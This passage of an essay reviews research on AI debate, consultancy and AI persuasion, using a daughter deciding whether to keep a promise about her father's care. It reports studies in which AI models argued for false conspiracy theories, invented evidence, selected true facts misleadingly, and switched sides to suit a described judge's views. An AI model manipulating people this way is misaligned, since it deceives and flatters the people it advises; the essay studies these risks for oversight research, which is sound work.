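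So the value of an opponent depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that adding an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the adviser is right and raises it by 30 points when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is wrong with probability *w*, the opponent improves the judge's overall accuracy only when

30*w* > 5(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 1/7.

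With these numbers, the daughter should listen to a single adviser if it is wrong one time in ten, but should add an opponent if it is wrong one time in five. On a factual question, she could estimate *w* from the adviser's record. On the moral part of her question, nobody knows what *w* is, or whether it has a value.

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each side and the two sides also attack each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these two effects by including a condition with one consultant for each side, neither of whom replies to the other. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after one consultant, 62.0% after two separate consultants and 65.7% after a debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the improvement came from hearing both cases.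 This is encouraging for the simplest advocate design, in which the daughter only reads a written case for each position.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later worked out more precisely when an opponent helps a judge who already has all the information. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles about patterns in grids. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, unlike an advocate with an assigned side.

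Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In three of them, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The judges improved mainly by rejecting wrong solutions they had accepted without the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The unsuccessful pairs met neither condition. In one of these, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when only the proposer spoke, but in 31% or less once a critic joined in. The judge had begun to report the critic's claims on trust, which is close to what deference means in moral matters. Elasky and colleagues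 also found that rebuttals after the critic's first statement had no measurable effect. They regard the two conditions as a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs, and they leave open whether the result extends to subjects where no program can check the answer.

Debate has also outperformed consultancy outside stories and puzzles. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate, whether they accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises such comparisons with the usual condition that the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. It also notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. So is the daughter if she asks only one AI system about her promise.

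### Whether a moral dispute offers the same advantages

Debate helped most when the judge lacked a text that would settle the question, when the debaters could prove that their quotations were real, and when the debaters knew more than the judge. Parts of a moral dispute can meet all three conditions.

Suppose the daughter's father wrote hundreds of letters about the years his own mother spent in a care home. The advocates have read them all, but the daughter hasn't. She wants to know what he was afraid of when he asked for her promise. One advocate quotes a letter complaining that strangers washed his mother. The other quotes a later letter saying that the nurses were kind and that the worst thing was how seldom anyone visited. This closely resembles the experiments with hidden stories, and two advocates would probably serve the daughter better here than one adviser who might show her only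 the first letter. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues studied, 52% of the judges' mistakes occurred when the consultant was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them.

Now suppose she has read all the letters and is sure that he was afraid of being abandoned. She still has to decide whether she may break the promise if she visits every day, and no hidden document contains the answer. This question is more like those on which Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over a judge working alone.

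She also has feelings about the question before anyone speaks, unlike the judges in the story experiments. In 91% of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They say that debate might work differently for judges with strong views, and for ethical and political questions. Their sample of mistaken verdicts after debates is small, but in 29% of the roughly two dozen cases, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition the judge already had.

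Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story that fits its answer. They tested AI judges with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. The judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because any free prose helped the side that was wrong.

In a moral debate, offering an alternative story is a normal way to argue. One advocate says the daughter is about to abandon her father when he is most helpless, and the other says she has already given more than anyone could ask. Both descriptions may fit every fact in the letters. The closest equivalent to a quotation is an example that the daughter can test against her own reactions, such as whether she would blame a friend who broke the same promise. Her reaction is real evidence of what she thinks, but the advocate chooses the example and its wording, and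 no software can verify that she is reacting to the relevant features.

It is risky to assume that more persuasive advocates would make moral verdicts better. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, so choosing the most convincing argument often meant choosing the better documented one. If a moral question leaves nothing to document, choosing the most convincing argument will favour whatever wording the judge likes best. It could still favour good reasons, but the story experiments do not show that it would.

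The debaters' advantage in knowledge over the judge is hardest to find in a moral dispute. An advocate may well know more than the daughter about dementia, the law and the history of arguments about promising. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and no one can check whether an AI system is better than the daughter at judging how much loyalty should count against her health. She also knows more than the advocates on some points, and they have to ask her what the promise meant to her and how ill she is.

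Michael and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. In their experiment, the right answer was whatever the question's author had in mind, but the answer to a real user's question may depend on the user's situation, values and goals. They suggest letting debaters gather this information first, and warn that a debater could use the conversation to get the user to accept a framing that leads her to an answer against her own interests. For example, an advocate might get the daughter to agree at the start that the question is whether she is "the kind of person who keeps her word". The advocate for the care home could then lose the debate even after winning every argument about nursing.

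Judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a capable opponent has had the chance to refute it and has failed. This advantage does not depend on a hidden text, so it could also work in moral argument wherever refutation is possible. If one advocate says that the daughter's view of promises would also oblige her to keep a promise made under threat, and the other has no reply, the daughter has learned something about her view. But if the advocates simply disagree about whether loyalty matters more than health, neither has refuted the other.

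### The nearest thing to a moral test

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions without known answers. They collected 250 moral dilemmas and 50 contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one dilemma, you have promised to drive your brother home from hospital after minor surgery, but then someone offers you a ticket to a concert you have wanted to attend since childhood.

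The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues first asked each model every question five times, and then again in different words. They treated each model's most common answer as its prior belief and dropped any question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 questions. Every pair of models then debated each question in three rounds of about 200 words per speaker, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winning side. In the main version, the two debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and each pair debated every question again with sides swapped. The judge read each debate twice, once with each side presented first, which gave 24 verdicts per question.

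Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend. If they described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice, the model often switched to the side it expected the judge to favour. It rarely switched without such a description. The actual judge played no character and had instructions to be objective, so the models were responding only to the description. The daughter could face the same problem if she told her advocates which way she was leaning and then let them choose their positions. If she assigned the positions instead, she would be sure to hear a case for each side, though an advocate could still tailor its case to her.

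**Arguing from belief.** Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The strongest debater, o3, had a rating of about 111 and the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about −88. With those ratings, o3 should have won roughly 76% of their debates, and it won 80%. Carro and colleagues also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models were more persuasive when defending their beliefs, and the same was true in consultancies. The researchers take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

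Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare each debater's arguments for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So the positions that did worse with one AI judge generally had the arguments that another AI judge rated higher. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems. A simpler possibility is that the debaters had to work harder to defend the less plausible side.

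In another version, the second debater could read the first debater's statement before replying and had the last word. The second debater won far more than half the debates in five of the six model pairings.

Over repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote simultaneously and 85.9% of the time when they took turns. Since each model defended each side equally often, a judge who always sided with the better debater would have split its verdicts evenly. A judge who tossed a coin would, on average, have given about 58% of 24 verdicts to whichever side won more often. Something about the positions therefore decided most of these debates, and Carro and colleagues think it was largely the judge's prior beliefs.

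This could also mean that the AI judge was responding to better reasons. Some of the dilemmas are not very difficult, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, or whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he does not have. Any sensible judge would choose the same side every time in these cases. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not record what the AI judge thought before each debate.

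The missing measurement also weakens the result about arguing from belief. AI models tend to share many moral views. In dilemmas between obeying the law and keeping a promise, for example, the four debaters consistently favoured the law. If the judge leaned the same way, a model defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's too. That alone could have made it more likely to win, so the result may have little to do with lying.

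The comparison with consultancy is more informative about manipulation. After hearing a single consultant, the judge chose its usual side only 77.7% of the time, so one consultant moved it away from that side more often than two opposing advocates did. Adding an opponent may have stopped the consultant from exploiting a weakness in the judge, or it may have stopped the judge from accepting a good reason to reconsider. The experiment cannot show which.

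The most serious limitation of the moral experiment is that a single small AI model gave all the verdicts, and people may respond to debates quite differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific claims from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly failed to improve. The paper on the moral experiment also describes its measure of the models' beliefs as relatively weak and says that the debaters were only slightly more capable than the judge. The lack of human judges matters most because an AI judge has no father and no promise to keep, so the experiment could not test how guilt or loyalty affects a verdict.

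### Which inferences hold

Results from debate experiments on questions with known answers carry over best to the factual parts of a moral question, as long as there is evidence that the judge has not seen but can verify. Examples include what the father wrote in his letters and the safety record of a particular care home. For these, the daughter should prefer two advocates who must quote their sources over one adviser who might leave something out. The results do not carry over to facts that nobody can establish yet, such as whether a digital mind feels anything.

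The evidence is weaker for conceptual disputes. None of the experiments set out to test whether debate clears up ambiguous words. In the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the wrong verdicts after debates, compared with 4% after consultancies. Slight differences in meaning accounted for another 8% of the wrong verdicts after debates and none after consultancies. These percentages represent only a handful of cases, but they suggest that two skilled speakers can confuse a question as well as clarify it. If the advocates disagree about what a "modest life" is, it seems safer to have them settle on a definition before they start.

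Checking an argument for consistency, as with the one about the three worlds, is closer to the programming problems and puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, because the judge can verify any flaw that an advocate points out. An advocate should help if it spots contradictions better than she does and she works through the steps herself instead of taking its word. One clear objection may help as much as a long exchange.

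These results do not carry over to basic value conflicts. The 88% accuracy that people reached on hidden stories has no equivalent when the daughter weighs loyalty against her health, because there is no answer for the advocates to know and no text for her to check. Her confidence would not help much either. People's confident verdicts in the story experiments were more reliable than their hesitant ones, but strong confidence about loyalty may only reflect how strongly she felt about it before the debate.

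The warnings about single advisers carry over to moral questions better than the successes of debate do. AI judges could not tell when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer, even though there was a right one. Judges would probably be no better at noticing bad advice about values, where they have less to check it against. This is a reason to distrust a single persuasive adviser, but it does not show that two advocates would give the daughter better advice.

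More capable systems widen the gap between these parts. On the stories, stronger debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend. But these trends come from models whose training encouraged honesty, and Michael and colleagues caution that better debaters might discover dishonest strategies that their participants never found. The daughter can at least catch an invented quotation when the advocates argue about her father's letters, but when they argue about how much she owes him, a stronger advocate may simply be better at finding words that move her.

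## Whether people are moved by the quality of an AI's moral argument

An opponent can show the daughter that a reason is bad, but this helps her only if the reason was influencing her. If she was responding to an advocate's fluency or apparent expertise, the opponent could refute every argument and leave the influence intact. Most of the evidence on this question comes from experiments in which people hear from one AI system at a time. Researchers vary the system's reasons, facts or record and measure how much people change their minds.

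### Two routes to persuasion

In 1986, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the standard account of this kind of influence. A person takes the *central route* when she changes her mind by thinking about the issue itself. She takes the *peripheral route* when she relies on an easier cue, such as the speaker's credentials. People are more likely to take the central route if the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to think it through.

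A person can take both routes at once. The daughter might accept the care home partly because an adviser points out that she will soon be unable to lift her father, and partly because the adviser sounds like a doctor. Relying on credentials is often sensible. Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that someone who learns from a physicist that matter has more than four phases has good reason to believe it without having checked it personally.

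In a debate, however, such cues are nearly useless. The two advocates may be copies of the same model, with the same fluency, confidence and record, so the daughter cannot use these to judge which one is right. Because the advocates differ only in what they argue, the debate can favour the better case only if she takes the central route.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people follow moral advice because of the arguments that come with it. Participants considered a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a stranger is pushed off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Before saying whether it was right to push him, each participant read advice either for or against sacrificing one life to save five.

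ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, soon after its release. Some people saw its recommendation followed by several sentences of argument. Others saw the same recommendation with the argument cut out. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser, and counted only the 1,269 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger:

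| Source of the advice | Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |

The advice made an enormous difference, but the arguments made none that the researchers could detect.

People did notice the arguments. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29). Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought it came from a moral adviser, though the words were identical. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority.

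Krügel and colleagues think that people wanted to escape a distressing choice, followed whatever advice they were given, and justified this to themselves afterwards. In their view, those who could not appeal to the adviser's authority appealed to the plausibility of the advice instead. The journal version, *Justification optional*, suggests only that advice "might" offer such an escape. The ratings could also reflect low expectations, since people who expected little from a chatbot in 2023 may have been impressed by a sensible paragraph.

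A few sentences of argument from an early chatbot may also have added little to the trolley dilemma, since anyone who reads it already knows that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible.

Landes and colleagues used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. People answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

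In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice from GPT-4o about each of six dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

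In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI. It gave some of them sensible advice and others absurd advice, such as recommending interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Everyone then read ordinary GPT-4o advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI, and answered again. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and people who had received absurd advice were not significantly less influenced than the others.

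Neither the adviser's credentials nor its record seemed to matter, so the third study tested whether its reasons were persuading people. The study had 663 participants and used only selfish advice. One group read GPT-4o's usual reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to match the length. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

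The bare recommendation made people's answers 6.94 points more selfish. The usual reasons did not have a significantly larger effect. The absurd reasons backfired, making answers 6.93 points more altruistic.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people checked whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and deferred to it unless something was obviously wrong, rather than weighing the reasons or trusting the adviser blindly. People often skim an AI-written email for blunders in the same way before sending it. The researchers had not predicted the backfire effect, so they recommend caution about that finding.

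People were also poor at reporting what had influenced them. Those who read the usual reasons were more likely to say the reasons made them rethink, but their answers did not change significantly more. A judge who sincerely says an argument persuaded her could therefore be mistaken.

The third study may understate the value of good reasons, because it compared mediocre reasons with no reasons. One of the reasons it used was that the extra $100 could pay for "future tech upgrades". In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The third study could also have missed a modest benefit from giving reasons. Its averages imply that the usual reasons moved people by about 10 points and the bare recommendation by about 7, and a difference that small could easily fail to reach significance.

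Even so, the ratings poorly predict what changed people's answers. In the second study, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22.2 points and altruistic advice by 14.8. This may be because most people already leaned towards altruism, so their answers had more room to move towards selfishness. Carro and colleagues found a similar gap between how highly AI debaters' arguments were rated and how many debates they won.

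The backfire effect is the most encouraging of these results for an advocate design. If it is real, bad reasons can lose an advocate support even where good reasons gain it none, so an opponent might benefit from exposing bad reasons. However, these participants already knew that laptops have no feelings. An opponent would need to produce the same reaction by pointing out flaws that the judge had missed.

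### Reasons that change judgements and behaviour

Research on arguments written by people is more mixed. Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their own choice, for the other option, or for both. People were more likely to switch after reading reasons only for the other option than reasons only for their own, so the content made some difference. But the effect was small, and most people kept their original answer whatever they read. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice more favourably.

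This is broadly consistent with the laptop experiments. In the third study, the average for the two groups who read the usual reasons or the bare recommendation fell from 25.3 to 16.9, still on the altruistic side. The people in the trolley experiment read the advice before giving an answer, which may be why it swayed so many of them. The daughter has not made up her mind either, so she may be more like them.

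Charitable giving provides a firmer test, because researchers can count the money. *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (Lindauer et al., 2020) tested an argument from the philosopher Peter Singer, a co-author. Singer argues that anyone who would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child should also help children dying far away. The researchers added an evolutionary explanation of why people care more about victims nearby. This argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need.

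*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) found that a story about a child who had benefited from donations made people more generous, while a philosophical argument alone made no clear difference. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also held a public contest to find an argument that would raise donations. The winning entry, by Lindauer and Singer, did so, but it also described children going blind from an infection that is cheap to treat, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the argument rather than the example.

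An AI system has since raised more money than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children. After a text conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 6 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude gave about 17 pence more.

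The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. If those facts moved people, that would be persuasion by relevant reasons. But people also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on techniques it had not been told to use, such as getting people to plan how they would donate and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The experiment does not show how much the facts and each of these techniques contributed.

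Together, these experiments make it likely that moral arguments sometimes work. They seem to work best when people already accept the value behind them. Most people accept that it is good to save a child's life, so an argument only has to show that a donation would do so, or that distance makes no difference. The daughter weighing loyalty against her own health already accepts both values, so an argument would have to change how much weight she gives to each. None of the charity experiments tested whether an argument can do that.

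### Facts, true and false

On political questions, AI systems seem to persuade people more through facts than through rhetoric. The Decoder describes experiments from 2025 in which Hackenburg and others compared eight strategies, including storytelling and reframing an issue to suit the listener's moral values. Supplying as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. However, the methods that made the systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

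Tailoring an argument to the listener seems to make it little more persuasive. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which customised messages and long conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. If political opinions are a fair guide, this makes it less likely that an advocate could gain great power over the daughter by adjusting each sentence to her last reaction.

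The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest why AI systems have an advantage over people. Before the donation experiment, they had persuaders discuss ten British policy questions with members of the public, including whether to legalise assisted suicide and whether to admit more immigrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had weeks to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else:

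| Persuader | Change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI systems limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 points |
| AI systems without limits | 13.9 points |

Without limits, the AI systems wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Once the researchers held the AI systems to a similar length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims they made in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the persuaders who made more such claims moved people further. Comparing the AI systems with and without limits, each doubling in the number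 of claims came with about

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6

extra points of attitude change. The limits changed length, speed and number of claims together, so they do not prove that the claims were responsible.

This also doesn't show that people took the central route. They may have considered all 37 claims, or they may have taken the length of the list as a sign that the case was strong. If they were assessing the claims, true ones should have persuaded them more than false ones.

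Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked at this using quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. The others did better or worse depending on what their persuader was arguing for:

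| Persuader | Right when the persuader argued for the correct answer | Right when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

In two quiz studies, AI systems were at least as persuasive when they were untruthful as when they were truthful. Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 when it was not. In the second study, which used partly different questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 17.5. The quiz takers' own knowledge protected them to some extent, since most of them still avoided the wrong answers.

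Claude's influence on the quiz takers declined over the ten questions when it argued for wrong answers, but not significantly when it argued for correct ones. After a person had stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The people who tested AdviceAI did not learn from its record in this way, probably because a quiz taker who knows the answer can be certain that the persuader is wrong, and so has reason to doubt it on the next question, while a person asking for moral advice seldom has that certainty.

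*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI could persuade people of falsehoods about as well as truths. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects.

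People in the first experiment rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale. They also thought they had learned more new information from the arguments for conspiracies. Just over a quarter of the checkable claims in favour of the theories were false. Costello and colleagues explain that people cannot check facts during a conversation, so an invented fact can persuade them as a real one would.

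The true side had an advantage in some respects. Arguing against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting one moved only 7% that far. In a later experiment, people also became much more willing to post messages against conspiracies after hearing the case against them. The case for conspiracies had little effect on what people were willing to post, even when it changed what they believed. The researchers think that people are more careful about what they say in public. If so, having judges explain their verdicts to others might help, but this experiment did not test that.

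The balance shifted more when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed true facts.

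Even conversations made up mostly of accurate claims could increase belief in a conspiracy. An AI system can select suggestive facts, leave out their context and arrange them to imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and note that fact-checkers cannot easily stop it because each statement is true. A second advocate is better placed to help because it can supply the missing context. If the first advocate truthfully tells the daughter that several residents died in a care home last winter, the second can add that the home specialises in end-of-life care.

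Later models responded differently when researchers asked them to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. GPT-5.2's behaviour is reassuring in an adviser, but if an advocate did the same when assigned an unpopular moral position, the judge would hear two cases for one side and none for the other.

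After a conversation that promoted a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, to below where it had started. The correction resembles an opponent's rebuttal in a debate, but the researchers had told participants which system to believe. The daughter would hear each advocate accuse the other and would have to decide for herself.

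### Outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that effects this large should be visible in elections and public opinion by now. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, but he finds no evidence of their persuasive power outside the lab. He thinks this is because AI systems can win an argument but "can't make you listen". Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and thinks AI systems probably do not out-persuade professionals in the real world, but that this is surprisingly hard to know.

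Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The conversations about policy in their experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and it is hard to hold someone's attention that long without paying them. They also point out that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

These obstacles do little to protect the daughter, who asked for the advice herself. Very little depended on the participants' answers in the experiments, but her decision will affect her and her father for years, so Petty and Cacioppo's account implies that she would think harder than they did. But if Krügel and colleagues are right that people accept advice to escape a painful choice, she may have a stronger reason than any of the participants to accept the first recommendation that seems good enough. The experiments cannot show which tendency would be stronger.

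### From one adviser to two

Studies of single advisers can show what an advocate is able to do to an undefended judge. They have shown that she may follow a recommendation without weighing the reasons for it, and that false claims can move her about as far as true ones. To apply these results to a debate, we need some assumption about how two opposing influences combine. The simplest is that they subtract. Suppose that each advocate's influence depends on its fluency *F*, which includes the sheer number of its claims, and on the quality of its reasons *Q*. The judge's change of mind is then

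*a*(*F*₁ − *F*₂) + *b*(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂),

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly she responds to each.

If the advocates are equally fluent, the first part is zero, however large *a* is. This is the hope behind using two advocates. The second part depends on *b*, which the experiments on moral advice suggest may be small. If so, the second part is also close to zero, and the judge ends up roughly where she began. The debate would have protected her from one-sided persuasion without improving her judgement, and consulting nobody would have protected her just as well.

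Single-adviser studies cannot show whether the influences subtract, or whether *b* stays the same when an opponent appears. There is reason to think it might rise. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

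Telling people that a message comes from an AI does not seem to solve this. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that such labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. An opposing AI would supply the objections that people no longer raise themselves. But it might also make people more passive, like the AI judges that did less of their own checking once a critic joined.

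An opponent also makes it harder to defer. The "seems good enough" test works when there is only one recommendation. If one advocate tells the daughter to keep her promise, the other tells her to break it, and both sound reasonable, she can't use the test to choose between them. She might then start to weigh the reasons, choose the advocate who sounds kinder, or go back to whatever she believed before. Only experiments that give people conflicting advice can show which of these they do.

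## Whether two equally skilled advocates cancel each other out

The hope that opposing advocates will offset each other's persuasive power is much older than AI. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, trace free speech protections, media ownership rules and adversarial courts to a long-standing belief that competition reveals more information.

The idea that equally skilled advocates cancel each other out seems to fit AI systems better than lawyers. A court cannot make two lawyers equally talented, but the daughter can have two copies of one model argue about her promise, with the same documents and word limit. Both sides would then have the abilities that make a single AI adviser worrying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, latest version) reports that AI systems changed the minds of 48% of people who initially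 opposed a policy, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. Nobody argued the other side to these people. An equally capable opponent could have made as many claims as quickly, and could also have attacked the first system's claims.

Both advocates can also use emotional tricks. If one describes the father weeping alone at night, the other can describe the daughter collapsing on the stairs while carrying him. Better still, it can point out that the first advocate has no grounds for thinking he would weep.

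Outside experiments, people may get some of this protection without any special procedure. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that people persuaded in one direction will probably also encounter persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign. Whatever led them to their original view is also likely to pull them back towards it after they stop talking to the AI system.

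Hackenburg and colleagues found results consistent with this when they surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The effect of the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The survey could not show whether people had met opposing arguments in the meantime or had forgotten what they heard. Either way, the daughter can't wait ten months for the effect to wear off if she has to accept or refuse a care home place this week. A debate would let her hear the opposing case before she decides.

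Stafford also thinks that facts limit what persuaders can do. If AI systems persuade mainly by citing evidence, both advocates have to draw on the same facts, and the one whose case fits them better has an advantage. He repeated the point in response to the 2026 experiments, adding that people are naturally somewhat sceptical and can choose whether to expose themselves to persuasion (quoted in Techdirt, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, 2026).

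The experiments themselves give less reason to rely on scepticism. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An opponent who can point out false claims is more valuable to people who don't notice them.

### An illustration with numbers

Two equally skilled advocates may not cancel each other out, because the judge may be easier to manipulate in one direction than in the other. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this.

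Let side A be the view that the daughter may break her promise and side B the view that she may not. If *p* is the probability that she sides with A, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *L* + *R* + *sX*.

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of A, which is 0 when the two sides are equally likely to win and positive when A is ahead. *L* is her prior leaning, *R* is how far the reasons favour A, and *s* is the skill that both advocates share. A side's *exploitability* is how far an advocate can use her biases on its behalf, apart from the quality of its reasons, and *X* is A's exploitability minus B's. *L*, *R* and *X* are negative when they favour B.

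Suppose the exploitable bias is 1.0 for an advocate of A and 1.2 for an advocate of B, because it is easier to make her feel guilty about a helpless parent than worried about herself. A single adviser with a skill of 5 who argued for B could move her log-odds by 5 × 1.2 = 6, which multiplies the odds of B by about 400. An equally skilled opponent would move them back by 5 × 1.0 = 5. The remaining shift of 1 multiplies the odds of B by only about 2.7, so the opponent removes most of the manipulation.

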